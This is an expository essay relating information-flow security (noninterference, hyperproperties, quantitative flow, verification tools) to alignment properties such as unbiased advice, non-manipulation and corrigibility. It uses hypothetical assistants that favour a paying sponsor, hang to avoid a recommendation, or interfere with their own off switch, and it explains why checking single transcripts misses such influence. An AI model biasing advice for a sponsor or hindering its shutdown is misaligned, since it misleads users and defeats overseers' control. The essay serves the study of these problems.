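# Noninterference, hyperproperties and quantitative information flow as models for alignment properties

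## Requirements that need more than one execution

Information-flow security is the part of computer security that studies which of a system's inputs can affect which of its outputs. Its best-known definition, noninterference, requires that changing a secret never changes what an outsider sees. Researchers later added a general theory of requirements on sets of executions (hyperproperties) and ways to measure how much information gets through when some leak is unavoidable (quantitative information flow). AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some of the properties it seeks sound similar to those in information-flow security, such as advice that is not influenced by a sponsor's money, or an agent that does not interfere with its own off switch. It is not obvious that the security definitions fit these properties.

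### Executions, traces and a four-line program

An execution is one run of a system, from its inputs to its outputs. Its trace is the recorded sequence of events or states. For a shopping assistant that runs on a language model, a trace might include the customer's question, the operator's instructions, every search the assistant made and the answer it gave.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all traces it can produce. Two systems with the same traces therefore count as the same system, even if their source code or their builders' intentions differ. For convenience, the paper also makes every trace infinite by repeating the final state of a run that stops, which does no harm here.

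Many requirements concern one trace at a time. For example, if a payment agent must never send a payment above a limit, an auditor can take any single trace and compare each payment in it with the limit. One payment above the limit means the system violates the requirement, whatever its other traces contain. Such a requirement is called a trace property. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system T satisfies it when every trace of T is in P, that is, when T ⊆ P. Clarkson and Schneider give as examples that a system never writes to the network after reading a file, and that every request eventually gets a response. No finite part of a trace can prove that a response will never come, but the second example is still a trace property because each trace satisfies or violates it independently of the others.

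Another requirement is that the advice does not depend on who pays the developer. The small program below recommends a laptop from one of two makers, Acme and Bolt. Bolt's laptop is cheaper, which is a legitimate reason to recommend it to people with little money.

```
read budget, sponsor
pick := "Acme"
if budget < 500 or sponsor = "Bolt" then pick := "Bolt"
output pick
```

Four of its executions:

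| Budget | Sponsor | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | Acme | Bolt |
| 400 | Bolt | Bolt |
| 900 | Acme | Acme |
| 900 | Bolt | Bolt |

The program is biased, but no single row of the table violates the requirement. Even the last row, which looks the most suspicious, could come from a program that recommends Bolt to everybody, regardless of sponsors. The same is true of any row anyone could add, because a program that always gives that row's output would also produce it. So no set P of acceptable traces can express the requirement. P would have to contain every trace of every program that meets the requirement. If traces record only inputs and outputs, that means every possible trace, so the biased program would pass too.

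The two rows with a budget of 900 reveal the program's fault, because only the sponsor differs between them and the answer changes. The two rows with a budget of 400 don't reveal it, because Bolt wins at that price with either sponsor. Comparing a 400 row with a 900 row doesn't reveal it either, since a customer's budget is supposed to affect the answer. A tester therefore has to vary the sponsor alone and find a budget at which doing so changes the answer. Chong's lecture slides, *Language-Based Security*, trace this comparison to Cohen's 1976 work on what Cohen called strong dependency. An output strongly depends on an input if two executions that differ only in that input can produce different outputs. Security, in these terms, is the absence of certain strong dependencies.

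A requirement that can be judged only by comparing two or more executions is a relational property. Some relational properties do not concern secrets or bias. Clarkson and Schneider compare two promises that a service provider might make. "The mean response time in each execution is under one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all executions is under one second" is not, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough fast ones offset it, and nobody can tell whether they do by looking at the slow execution alone.

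### Why watching one run is not enough

The distinction matters in practice because many security mechanisms work on one execution at a time. Access control, which checks that whoever requests an operation has the right to it, is a trace property. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out that access checks restrict the release of information but do not control where it goes afterwards, so a program authorized to read a file may still pass on its contents.

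Even a monitor that tracks information as it moves through the program can miss a leak. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 only if a secret bit is 1. When the secret bit is 1, the monitor can detect and flag a write to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the secret bit is 0, no such write happens, so the monitor has nothing to flag, but anyone who reads the public variable still learns that the secret is 0. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow. The laptop program also has one. With Acme as sponsor and a budget of 900, the third line changes nothing, but the answer "Acme" depends on the sponsor just as much as "Bolt" would have.

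For an AI system, this means that reading transcripts one at a time, however carefully, cannot establish that the sponsor makes no difference. A transcript might contain something incriminating, such as reasoning that mentions the sponsor's payments. This would be good evidence about what the other executions look like, but it would not itself be a violation, and its absence would not show that the system complies.

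### High and low

Security researchers label inputs and outputs high or low, terms that come from levels of security clearance. High inputs must not affect low outputs. In the laptop program, the sponsor is a high input and the recommendation is a low output. The budget is a low input, so it may affect any output. If the program also printed an invoice for the sponsor, the invoice would be a high output and could depend on the sponsor.

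The labels have two readings. In the confidentiality reading, the high input is a secret and the low output is whatever an observer can see, so the secret must not reach the observer. In the integrity reading, the high input comes from somebody untrusted and the low output is an action that people rely on, so the input must not influence the action. Biba noticed in the 1970s that the two mirror each other. Li, Mao and Zdancewic show this in *Information Integrity Policies* by using the same formula for both, calling the data "secret" and "public" for confidentiality and "tainted" and "untainted" for integrity.

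The laptop program fails on both readings, and the same pair of executions shows it. A customer with a budget of 900 who hears "Bolt" can work out that Bolt is paying, which is a leak. The sponsor's money has also changed the advice, which is a loss of integrity. For alignment the second complaint is usually the one that matters. (A warning for anyone who goes on to the security literature: papers on integrity often call trusted data "high-integrity", which turns the labels upside down. It is less confusing to let "high" mean, always, the input that must not matter.)

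Someone has to choose what counts as a low output, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Sabelfeld and Myers list ways a program can reveal a secret without printing it, including how long it runs, whether it finishes, and how much electrical power it draws. They conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what people can observe. The same is true of advice. For example, an assistant might always name the same laptop but describe Bolt's machines a little more warmly when Bolt is the sponsor. It passes if the low output is the name of the laptop, but fails if the low output is the full text of the answer.

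### When the system is random

So far we have assumed that the same inputs always give the same output. Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, so two runs on identical inputs may well differ. A difference between two outputs therefore no longer proves that a difference in inputs caused it.

Comparing the sets of possible outputs instead is too weak, as an example that Sabelfeld and Myers adapt from earlier work shows. A program holds a secret four-digit PIN. With some probability it prints the PIN, and otherwise it prints a random number from 0 to 9999. Every number in that range is a possible output whatever the PIN is, so the set of possible outputs never changes. But if the probability is one half, the program prints the true PIN slightly more than half the time and each other number about once in 20,000 runs, so a handful of runs reveals the PIN.

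Replacing "same output" with "same probability distribution over outputs" fixes this. In Chong's formulation, the distribution of low outputs must be independent of the high inputs. This condition correctly rejects the PIN program.

It also makes testing harder, because a pair of traces is no longer enough to show a violation. Suppose a model recommends Bolt to a certain kind of customer in 45% of its answers when Bolt pays and in 30% when Acme pays. Any two of those answers could have come from an unbiased model. With a hundred runs for each sponsor, a gap of 15 percentage points is a little over two standard errors, which is only enough to raise suspicion, and those runs cover only one kind of customer. No number of samples can show that two distributions are exactly equal, only that the difference is probably small.

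### Influence that must be there

Non-manipulation and corrigibility are the alignment properties that best test these ideas. An AI system manipulates a person when it steers their beliefs or choices by bypassing their judgement, for instance with a false impression or pressure, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. An AI system is corrigible when it readily lets the people responsible for it correct, change or shut it down.

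Corrigibility and non-manipulation each forbid some influence, as security properties do. But corrigibility also requires some influence, because an order to shut down has to change what the system does. Even non-manipulation cannot forbid all influence on people's choices, since advice that never changes anybody's mind is useless.

Rules against influence don't ensure that a program uses the inputs it should. A program that recommends an Acme laptop to everyone is not influenced by the sponsor, but it also ignores the customer's budget, which makes it a bad adviser. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty with integrity. In their example, downloaded code is supposed to store a file handle (a number that a program uses to refer to an open file) and return it later. The code instead subtracts the number from itself and so always returns zero. It passes every information-flow check because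 no untrusted input affects the result, but the result is useless to a program that needs the handle. This loss would not matter for confidentiality, since destroying a secret only makes it safer. They compare it to shredding the paper that the secret is on.

They suggest adding invariants, which are conditions that the data must always meet. For example, an array index must stay between 1 and 10, or no file may carry the date June 32nd. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, also treats preserving an invariant as a facet of integrity, separate from independence from untrusted input. Invariants rule out some garbage, but a program that always returns 1 keeps the index in range and doesn't depend on untrusted input, so it meets both requirements even though it also ignores the input it should use.

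Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* comes closer to what is missing by distinguishing two faults, contamination and suppression. Their examples are faulty versions of a program that should output only a trusted input t. If the program outputs all of t together with an untrusted input u, the output is contaminated. If it scrambles t with random noise, nothing untrusted gets in, but part of t is suppressed. Scrambling t with u causes both faults. Contamination is the mirror image of a leaked secret, and they measure it with the same formula, but they found no meaningful confidentiality counterpart to suppression. An operator's correction that never affects the system's behaviour looks a lot like suppression, which suggests that a theory developed mainly for keeping secrets will have less to offer there.

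Only some parts of corrigibility require comparing executions. "The system halts within a minute of the command" is an ordinary trace property, which can be checked on one execution. But a single trace doesn't show whether the system did anything earlier to make the command less likely, just as a single row of the laptop table is uninformative. An account of these properties in the language of security therefore has to rule out influence from the wrong sources and ensure that influence from the right sources gets through. Researchers designed the relational definitions for the first task. It is an open question whether the same definitions can also handle the second, or whether it needs something that security researchers never had to build.

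## Noninterference: outputs that do not depend on chosen inputs

The comparison that exposed the biased laptop program tests for a standard, general property that Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a system as a state machine. Users give commands, each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and what a user sees depends on the current state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if nothing G does changes what G′ sees.

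To make this exact, take any sequence of commands w and delete every command that came from G, leaving the rest in order. Researchers call this deletion a purge. Then run the machine from its initial state twice, once on w and once on the purged sequence. Noninterference requires that

out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge(w)), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

where run(w) is the state after w, and out(s, u) is what u sees in state s. In Goguen and Meseguer's own example, the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a certain file do not interfere with user u. If the file did not exist at the start, u always gets the answer that it doesn't exist, whatever other users have done with it since.

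The definition of noninterference doesn't mention any mechanism, such as passwords or access checks. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, considers this its main advantage over older definitions based on access control, because a perverse system can follow the access rules literally and still be obviously insecure.

A purge deletes commands but not the initial state, so the definition doesn't protect secrets already in the machine at the start. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong acknowledge this in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, where a program may print the initial value of any variable because no high user supplied it. This is a serious gap for language models. If a developer trained an assistant on data that favoured Bolt, the favouritism is part of the initial state, and deleting the sponsor's later messages won't change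 the assistant's answers.

### A machine that passes and a machine that fails

The laptop program becomes a state machine with two bits of state, both 0 at the start. The bit `tight` records whether the customer has said that money is tight, and `paid` records whether Bolt has paid. The customer's command `economize` sets `tight` to 1, and the sponsor's command `pay` sets `paid` to 1. The customer's screen always shows the current recommendation, under one of two rules:

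```
honest machine:  show "Bolt" if tight = 1, otherwise "Acme"
biased machine:  show "Bolt" if tight = 1 or paid = 1, otherwise "Acme"
```

On the biased machine, the one-command sequence `pay` leaves "Bolt" on the screen. The purged sequence is empty and leaves "Acme", so the sponsor interferes with the customer through the branch on `paid`. The sequence `economize, pay` would have hidden this, just as the budget of 400 did in the earlier table. The honest machine also records the payment, but its screen never depends on the record. High commands may change the state in any way that never affects a low output.

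### Proving noninterference one step at a time

Nobody can try every sequence of commands, because there are infinitely many. The usual proof method, unwinding, replaces them with conditions on single steps. The prover first chooses an equivalence relation ~ on states, where s ~ t is meant to say that s and t look the same to the low user, now and later. Three conditions then have to hold:

- Output consistency: if s ~ t, the low user sees the same output in s and in t.
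- Step consistency: if s ~ t, the same command takes s and t to states that are again related.
- Local respect: a high command takes any state s to a state related to s.

For the honest machine, let two states be related when they have the same value of `tight`. The screen depends only on `tight`, which gives output consistency. Running the same command in two related states produces states with the same value of `tight`, which gives step consistency. The command `pay` does not change `tight`, which gives local respect.

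Rushby proves that these conditions suffice by induction on the length of the sequence, showing that if s ~ t, then running w from s and purge(w) from t ends in related states. This is trivial for the empty sequence. For the inductive step, assume the claim holds for sequences of n commands and add a command c at the front. If c is low, purge keeps it, both runs execute it, and step consistency keeps the states related. If c is high, only the run on the full sequence executes it. The new state is related to s by local respect, and s is related to t, so the two runs are still in related states. In both cases, the induction hypothesis covers the remaining n commands. Starting both runs in the initial state and applying output consistency at the end gives equal outputs, which is noninterference.

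The biased machine fails with the same relation, because two states with `tight` = 0 can show different laptops. Separating those two states repairs output consistency but breaks local respect, since `pay` leads from one to the other. No other relation would work either. As van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, recall, every deterministic machine with noninterference has an unwinding relation, provided that one leaves out states the machine can never reach. (Relate two states whenever no future sequence of commands would let the low user tell them apart.)

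UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) warns that the theorem covers the model but not necessarily a machine built from it. A proof of this kind also requires a relation that people can write down and check, which is easy with four states but looks very hard for a large neural network.

### When the same inputs can give different outputs

Goguen and Meseguer's equation assumes a deterministic machine. If the machine is nondeterministic, run(w) is no longer a single state. Researchers have proposed several replacements for the equation, which differ in the information flows they allow.

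Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) requires that the low user can never rule out any high input. Write view(r) for everything the low user does and sees in an execution r, and high(r) for its high inputs. The version for inputs is:

for every possible low view v and every sequence h of high inputs of matching length, some execution r has view(r) = v and high(r) = h.

This definition ignores probabilities, so it accepts the earlier program that prints either a secret PIN or a random number. Meyers (2019), in *Secure Typed Languages*, gives a similar program and warns that a later version could leak the secret by always printing it, which the original allowed. Security researchers call this a refinement attack. Meyers considers nondeducibility good enough for integrity, though not for confidentiality. Even for integrity, it is hard to accept when the output is advice, because an assistant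 that recommends Bolt more often when Bolt pays can still give either answer whoever pays, and so satisfies the definition.

The formula also does not specify the direction in which information flows. It requires only that every low view can occur together with every high input. For this reason, McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* calls nondeducibility a theory of information sharing and not of flow.

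Generalized noninterference, which McCullough proposed, starts from a complete execution and alters its high inputs. The system must be able to absorb the change by adjusting only high outputs:

for every execution r and every sequence h of high inputs of matching length, some execution r′ has high(r′) = h and view(r′) = view(r).

In this form, for a machine that accepts any input at any time, the condition is equivalent to the input version of nondeducibility, because every possible low view is the view of some execution. (Sutherland's general idea is wider because it can also apply to high outputs.) It therefore has the same weakness. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) illustrates this weakness with three parallel assignments to one public variable, which set it to true, to false and to a secret bit. Both final values are possible whatever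 the secret is. But if the scheduler, which chooses the next assignment to run, tends to run the third one last, the variable usually ends up with the secret's value.

Wittbold and Johnson found a leak that does not depend on probabilities. As O'Neill and colleagues present it, a program repeatedly picks a bit x, shows it to the high user, reads a bit y from the high user, and prints x xor y to the low user (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match). Nondeducibility on inputs holds because y could have been 0 or 1 whatever the low user sees. But a high user who wants to send a bit z can enter z xor x, and the program then prints x xor z xor x, which is z.

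Wittbold and Johnson's remedy, nondeducibility on strategies, protects the rule by which the high user chooses inputs as well as the inputs themselves. A strategy π is a function from what the high user has seen and done so far to the next high input. Let Views(π) be the set of low views that can occur when the high user follows π. The definition is:

Views(π₁) = Views(π₂) for all high strategies π₁ and π₂.

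The xor program fails because "always send 0" and "always send 1" produce different low views. The definition still compares only sets of possible views, so it does not detect a strategy that just makes some view more likely. In AI systems, a sponsor, or an attacker who plants text for an assistant to read, may be able to watch the assistant's replies and adapt. Testers who write all their sponsor messages in advance never try such a strategy. Strategies matter only for nondeterministic programs, as Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*.

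The extra protection is harder to verify. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) studies finite machines whose users share a clock. The memory needed to check such a machine grows polynomially with its size for nondeducibility on inputs, but can grow exponentially for nondeducibility on strategies. McCullough's restrictiveness, which requires an unwinding relation for the nondeterministic machine, implies both properties and takes only polynomial time to check, but it rejects some machines that are secure against every strategy. McCullough devised it because joining two systems that satisfy a weaker definition can produce an insecure one.

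Observational determinism goes furthest. It requires the low user's observations to be the same in all executions with the same low inputs, whatever the high inputs are and whatever choices the system makes:

for all executions r and r′, if low inputs(r) = low inputs(r′), then low outputs(r) = low outputs(r′).

This rules out refinement attacks, because the low user sees no choices that a refinement could later resolve in a way that leaks secrets. Which leaks remain possible depends on how one compares outputs. Zdancewic and Myers deliberately ignore a program's total running time, which an outsider could measure. They also compare the history of each variable separately, so the order in which two public variables change can still reveal a secret.

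The definition also rejects many harmless programs, including one that uses no secret and prints a random number. Snelting (2018), in *Low-Deterministic Security For Low-Nondeterministic Programs*, calls the definition unsuitable for practical purposes for this reason. A language model that samples its answers fails it even when no sponsor is mentioned. Chong's condition on the distribution of low outputs fits such a model better than any of these definitions.

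### Programs that never finish

Many definitions compare two executions only if both of them finish. Researchers call these definitions termination-insensitive:

if low inputs(r) = low inputs(r′), and r and r′ both terminate, then low outputs(r) = low outputs(r′).

They do this for convenience, because it is hard to prove that a program always terminates. The drawback is that a program can still reveal a secret by hanging. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that reads a high input, loops forever if the input is 0, and otherwise prints 1 to the low user. Anyone who receives the 1 knows that the input was not 0. Their definition rejects this program, but a termination-insensitive one accepts it.

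Zdancewic and Myers estimated this leak at one bit on average and followed common practice in ignoring it. The estimate suits a program that produces output once, at the end, but not one that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a secret number and hangs. That program passes a rule that requires two runs to agree only until the shorter output ends, even though it reveals the whole number.

An assistant can also bias its advice by hanging. Suppose a laptop assistant sponsored by Bolt never finishes its answer when the right answer is Acme. Every recommendation customers receive is correct, so the assistant satisfies the termination-insensitive definition, but it never recommends Acme.

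### Letting some information through

Strict noninterference rules out many useful programs, and in Meyers's words, "The real security goal is not noninterference." A login page has to tell visitors whether their password was right, which depends on the secret password. A company may want to publish the average of its confidential salaries. The laptop assistant has a similar problem. If it honestly tells customers "Bolt pays us", its output depends on the sponsor, so strict noninterference forbids the disclosure.

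Programmers therefore mark exceptions, using declassification to release chosen secret information and endorsement to accept chosen untrusted data. Meyers illustrates endorsement with the game Battleship, where one player's program accepts the opponent's move after checking that the rules allow it. An automatic check of the code cannot determine whether an exception is justified, because that depends on the application.

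Exceptions to noninterference need limits. In the password example, the program may release whether a guess matches the stored password. But an attacker who can overwrite the stored password with another secret can use the same exception to test guesses about that secret. Myers calls this attack laundering.

Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sort the limits on declassification by four questions: what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Laundering is a failure of control over who. Robust declassification prevents it by requiring that an attacker cannot make the system release more than it would anyway. If s[a] is the starting state s after an attack a, and ≈ means that the attacker cannot tell two resulting executions apart, the condition is:

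if s[a] ≈ s′[a], then s[a′] ≈ s′[a′], for all states s and s′ and all attacks a and a′.

Checking it means comparing four executions, against two for noninterference.

The sponsor disclosure shows why limiting what information is released is not always enough. A natural formula for such a limit requires two executions with the same low inputs and the same released value to have the same low outputs. But once the sponsor's name counts as released, two executions with different sponsors no longer have to agree on any low output, so the biased program passes. The assistant needs a limit on where the information may flow, so that the sponsor's name may affect the disclosure line while the recommendation itself stays under strict noninterference. Intransitive policies, which let information pass only through a named intermediary, are one way to express such a limit. A limit on when information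 may flow could also require the assistant to choose its recommendation before it looks up who is paying.

### Noninterference as the absence of a causal effect

The proofs so far assume that somebody can inspect the system, which customers and regulators often can't do. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) considered outsiders who wanted to know how Google uses information about visitors to select advertisements. They proved that a system has interference exactly when its high inputs have a causal effect on its low outputs while its low inputs stay fixed.

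Their theorem uses the probabilistic version of noninterference and Judea Pearl's definition of an effect. Pearl describes a system by equations, one for each variable that depends on others, and represents an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value. X has an effect on Y, with Z fixed at z, if there are values x₁ and x₂ such that

distribution of Y after setting X := x₁ and Z := z ≠ distribution of Y after setting X := x₂ and Z := z.

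If X is the high inputs, Y the low outputs and Z the low inputs, this is a failure of probabilistic noninterference, because changing only the high inputs changes the distribution of the low outputs.

An outsider can therefore use the methods of a randomized trial, but cannot reach certainty. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no analysis of this kind can guarantee a finding of either interference or noninterference. If an analysis reports interference after a series of interactions, it could be wrong, because a system that ignores its inputs might happen to produce the same outputs in the same order. A report of noninterference could also be wrong, because a system that behaved well in those interactions might respond to the high input in others.

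Randomization makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for a difference in outputs. For example, a tester might open eight fresh conversations with the laptop assistant, using the same question and budget in each. The tester draws lots to choose four in which the operator's instructions name Bolt as the sponsor, and the other four name Acme. The assistant recommends Bolt in all four Bolt conversations and Acme in all four others. If the sponsor had no effect, the same eight answers would have appeared however the lots had fallen. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four conversations out of eight matches every answer to its sponsor, so the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. This is a permutation test, which Tschantz and colleagues favour because it requires little knowledge of how the system works inside.

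The test's reliability depends on how well the experiment is controlled. If the four Bolt conversations all took place in the morning and the provider updated the model at noon, the tester could mistake the update's effect for the sponsor's influence. Google's advertising system is particularly hard to test because it keeps a memory of past interactions that outsiders cannot reset. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations is easier to test, though a negative result still applies only to the budgets tested.

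A positive result may also come from a larger system than the one the tester meant to test. Google might pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, whose response then changes the advertisements Google shows. The experiment would detect the combined effect of Google and the advertiser, even if Google alone satisfied noninterference. Similarly, an assistant might include its sponsor's name in a web search and get back pages that favour Bolt. The experiment would show that the sponsor affects the advice, but not whether the assistant or the search engine needs fixing.

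## Hyperproperties: stating and checking properties of sets of executions

Noninterference, observational determinism and generalized noninterference are all conditions on a system's whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider gave such conditions one general form. Whereas a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, a hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, each taken as its set of traces. A system T satisfies H when

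T ∈ H.

No set of acceptable traces could exclude the biased laptop program, but a hyperproperty can, because it is a set of trace sets. It can contain the trace sets of the unbiased programs and leave out that of the biased one, even though these sets overlap. Each trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P.

Any requirement that depends only on a system's traces is a hyperproperty by definition, so we learn almost nothing about how to check a requirement from knowing that it is one. To check it, we need to know what a violation looks like.

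### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

A safety property rules out something bad that shows up in a finite part of a trace and can't be undone later, such as a payment above the limit. A liveness property requires something good that remains possible however the trace begins, such as an eventual response to a request.

Clarkson and Schneider carry both ideas over to systems by replacing the finite trace with a finite set M of finite traces. Write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace of T, so that somebody could have observed M by running T a few times. Then H is hypersafety if

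for every system T not in H, there is some M ≤ T such that no system T′ with M ≤ T′ is in H.

M is then conclusive evidence, because any system that can produce it violates H, whatever else that system does. H is hyperliveness if

for every M, there is some system T in H with M ≤ T.

No finite set of observations can prove that a hyperliveness property has been violated. For example, the requirement that the mean response time over all executions be under one second is a hyperliveness property, because enough fast executions could always offset the slow ones seen so far. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property.

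A hypersafety property is k-safety if every violation can be shown by a set M of at most k traces. Observational determinism is 2-safety because two traces with the same low inputs and different low outputs prove a violation, and adding more traces cannot undo it. If a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate executions, showing a violation may take k traces. If k has no upper bound, the requirement is still hypersafety but is not k-safety for any fixed k.

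Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is also 2-safety if every system under consideration is a deterministic state machine. Clarkson and Schneider classed it as hypersafety in the 2008 version of their paper and added this restriction in the 2009 version. If nondeterministic systems are allowed, a trace and its purged counterpart may have different low outputs while a third trace, not yet observed, has the same purged inputs and matches the first trace's low outputs.

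Generalized noninterference requires that for any two traces t₁ and t₂ there is a trace t₃ with the high inputs of t₁ and everything the low user does and sees in t₂. A tester who has observed t₁ and t₂ but not t₃ has not shown a violation, since t₃ may appear in a later run. Adding the missing combinations to any finite set of observations gives a system that satisfies the definition, so generalized noninterference is hyperliveness and is not k-safety for any k.

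Some requirements are neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. Clarkson and Schneider's example is termination-sensitive noninterference, for programs that give their output when they finish. It requires that any two executions with the same low inputs either both finish with the same low outputs or both run forever. Two such executions that finish with different low outputs prove a violation, so the requirement is not hyperliveness. It is not hypersafety either, because it is also violated when one execution finishes and the other runs forever, and no finite part of the second shows that it will never finish.

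### Two formulas, read aloud

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a language called HyperLTL for writing such requirements. It extends linear-time temporal logic, which describes a single trace with operators such as G, "at every step". HyperLTL adds names for traces and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), so one formula can compare several traces. In slightly simplified notation, observational determinism is

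∀π ∀π′: low inputs(π) = low inputs(π′) at the start → G (low outputs(π) = low outputs(π′)).

In words, any two executions that start with the same low inputs have the same low outputs at every step.

The other formula expresses noninference, a variant of noninterference in which λ stands for a dummy input:

∀π ∃π′: G (high inputs(π′) = λ) ∧ G (low(π) = low(π′)).

The formula means that for every execution there is another in which all high inputs are dummies and which looks the same to the low user at every step. For an assistant that recommends laptops, this means that any conversation a customer has with it could also have taken place with no sponsor. The biased program fails because, at a budget of 900, it recommends Bolt if and only if Bolt pays.

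Generalized noninterference has the pattern ∀∀∃. A limit on what information a program may declassify fits the "for all pairs" pattern. Clarkson and colleagues can even put a limit on leakage into the language. For a deterministic program with a uniformly distributed secret, "at most n bits leak" means that no 2ⁿ + 1 executions have the same low inputs and all different low outputs. (The bits here are those of min-entropy leakage, which is based on an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.)

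HyperCTL* extends HyperLTL by allowing quantifiers in the middle of a formula. In *A shallow embedding of HyperCTL∗*, Rabe, Lammich and Popescu used a proof assistant to verify that a HyperCTL* formula captures Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference.

### Why "for all" survives refinement

Developers often start with a specification that leaves choices open, then refine it by settling those choices, which removes traces. If T′ ⊆ T and T satisfies a formula whose quantifiers are all "for all", then T′ satisfies it too, because any traces that violated the formula in T′ would also be in T. The same argument covers all of hypersafety. If some M shows that T′ violates a hypersafety property, then M ≤ T as well, so T already violated it.

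A formula with "there exists" has no such guarantee, because refinement may remove the trace it needs. Suppose a specification lets an assistant recommend either laptop to a customer with a budget of 900, regardless of who pays or whether anyone does. This satisfies noninference. A programmer then implements it by recommending Bolt when Bolt pays and Acme otherwise. The specification allowed every one of these answers, but the implementation violates noninference because no customer would hear "Bolt" unless Bolt had paid.

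Observational determinism would have rejected the specification in the first place, since two customers with the same budget could get different answers.

### What the quantifiers cost

A model checker is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite model. The difficulty of the check depends heavily on the quantifiers in the property.

A model checker can find a violation of a "for all pairs" formula by following two executions side by side and storing only the current state of each. In a model with a million states, that takes about 20 bits per execution. To find a violation of a "for every execution there exists another" formula, the checker has to show that no execution matches the one it is following, so it must track the set of all states that a matching execution could be in. Storing one such set takes a million bits, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible sets.

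The complexity results of Clarkson and colleagues follow this pattern. For a fixed formula, checking observational determinism takes memory that grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while checking noninference or generalized noninterference takes memory that grows polynomially. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" can add another exponential to the memory required. Their 2014 prototype checked models of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but could not handle models of 1,000 states.

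Tools have improved since then, but existential quantifiers are still the hard part to check. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) reports that users of the model checker MCHyper must supply the executions needed to satisfy an existential quantifier. Another tool, HyperQB, finds these executions automatically but checks only traces up to a finite length.

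Macedo and Pacheco built a tool for models written in Alloy, a specification language for software designs, and tried it on a conference that reviews papers. One reviewer must learn nothing about papers assigned only to others. They compared three kinds of editor:

| How the editor decides on a paper | Noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the most favourable review of that paper | Holds | Holds |
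| Picks any one of that paper's reviews | Fails | Holds |
| Picks any review of any paper | Not reported | Fails |

An editor who picks freely among a paper's own reviews uses no secret, but violates the "for all pairs" version of noninterference that Macedo and Pacheco use, because the same reviews can lead to different decisions. Generalized noninterference allows this and is violated only when reviews of other papers can affect the decision. The positive results hold only for small models, with at most three reviewers and three papers in the example, so a larger model might still have a violation.

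### Two copies of one program

Ordinary verification tools check a single execution against an assertion. Self-composition lets them check 2-safety properties by putting two executions into one program. The method is to copy the program, rename the copy's variables, require the low inputs to be equal, and assert at the end that the low outputs are equal. For the laptop program:

```
assume budget = budget'

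pick := "Acme"
if budget < 500 or sponsor = "Bolt" then pick := "Bolt"

pick' := "Acme"
if budget' < 500 or sponsor' = "Bolt" then pick' := "Bolt"

assert pick = pick'
```

Nothing requires the two sponsors to be equal, so the verifier has to cover every combination. If the budget is below 500, both copies pick Bolt and the assertion holds. From 500 upwards, each copy picks Bolt only if its own sponsor is Bolt, so the assertion fails when exactly one sponsor is Bolt. As a counterexample, the verifier can report a budget of 900 with sponsors Acme and Bolt, the same two rows that first exposed the program. If a programmer deletes `or sponsor = "Bolt"` and its primed counterpart, both picks depend only on the shared budget, and the verifier can prove the assertion for all inputs.

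Clarkson and Schneider show that running k copies of a system in parallel turns every k-safety property into an ordinary safety property of the combined system. The drawback is that the combined system can have up to nᵏ states if the original has n.

The version above, which runs one copy after the other, also ignores leaks through termination, because the program never reaches the assertion if either copy hangs. Clarkson and colleagues point out that self-composition doesn't seem able to handle formulas that mix "for all" with "there exists". An assertion can compare the two executions it is given, but it can't search for a second execution that satisfies the formula.

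### When the requirement is about probabilities

For assistants that sample their answers, the requirement has to compare probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider state probabilistic noninterference as a hyperproperty:

for all initial states s and s′ that look the same to the low user, and every finite sequence t of low events, Pr(t from s) = Pr(t from s′).

Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities in HyperLTL for future work. In 2018, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour published HyperPCTL, a temporal logic for probabilistic hyperproperties (cited in *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, 2020).

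Refinement can break secrecy here even when the definition contains no "there exists". Suppose a program encrypts one bit by either flipping it or leaving it alone, with equal probability. Both ciphertexts are then equally likely whatever the message is. If a refinement removes the flip, which is one of the two allowed behaviours, the ciphertext is the same as the message. Clarkson and Schneider class this kind of secrecy as hypersafety among encryption schemes with finitely many keys, but warn that stepwise refinement does not apply to it.

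They also class probabilistic noninterference as hypersafety when the system has finitely many states. This classification depends on traces that record the probability of each step, so it helps testers who have the model and can read off and compare those probabilities. It is less help to a customer or an auditor, who sees only the answers.

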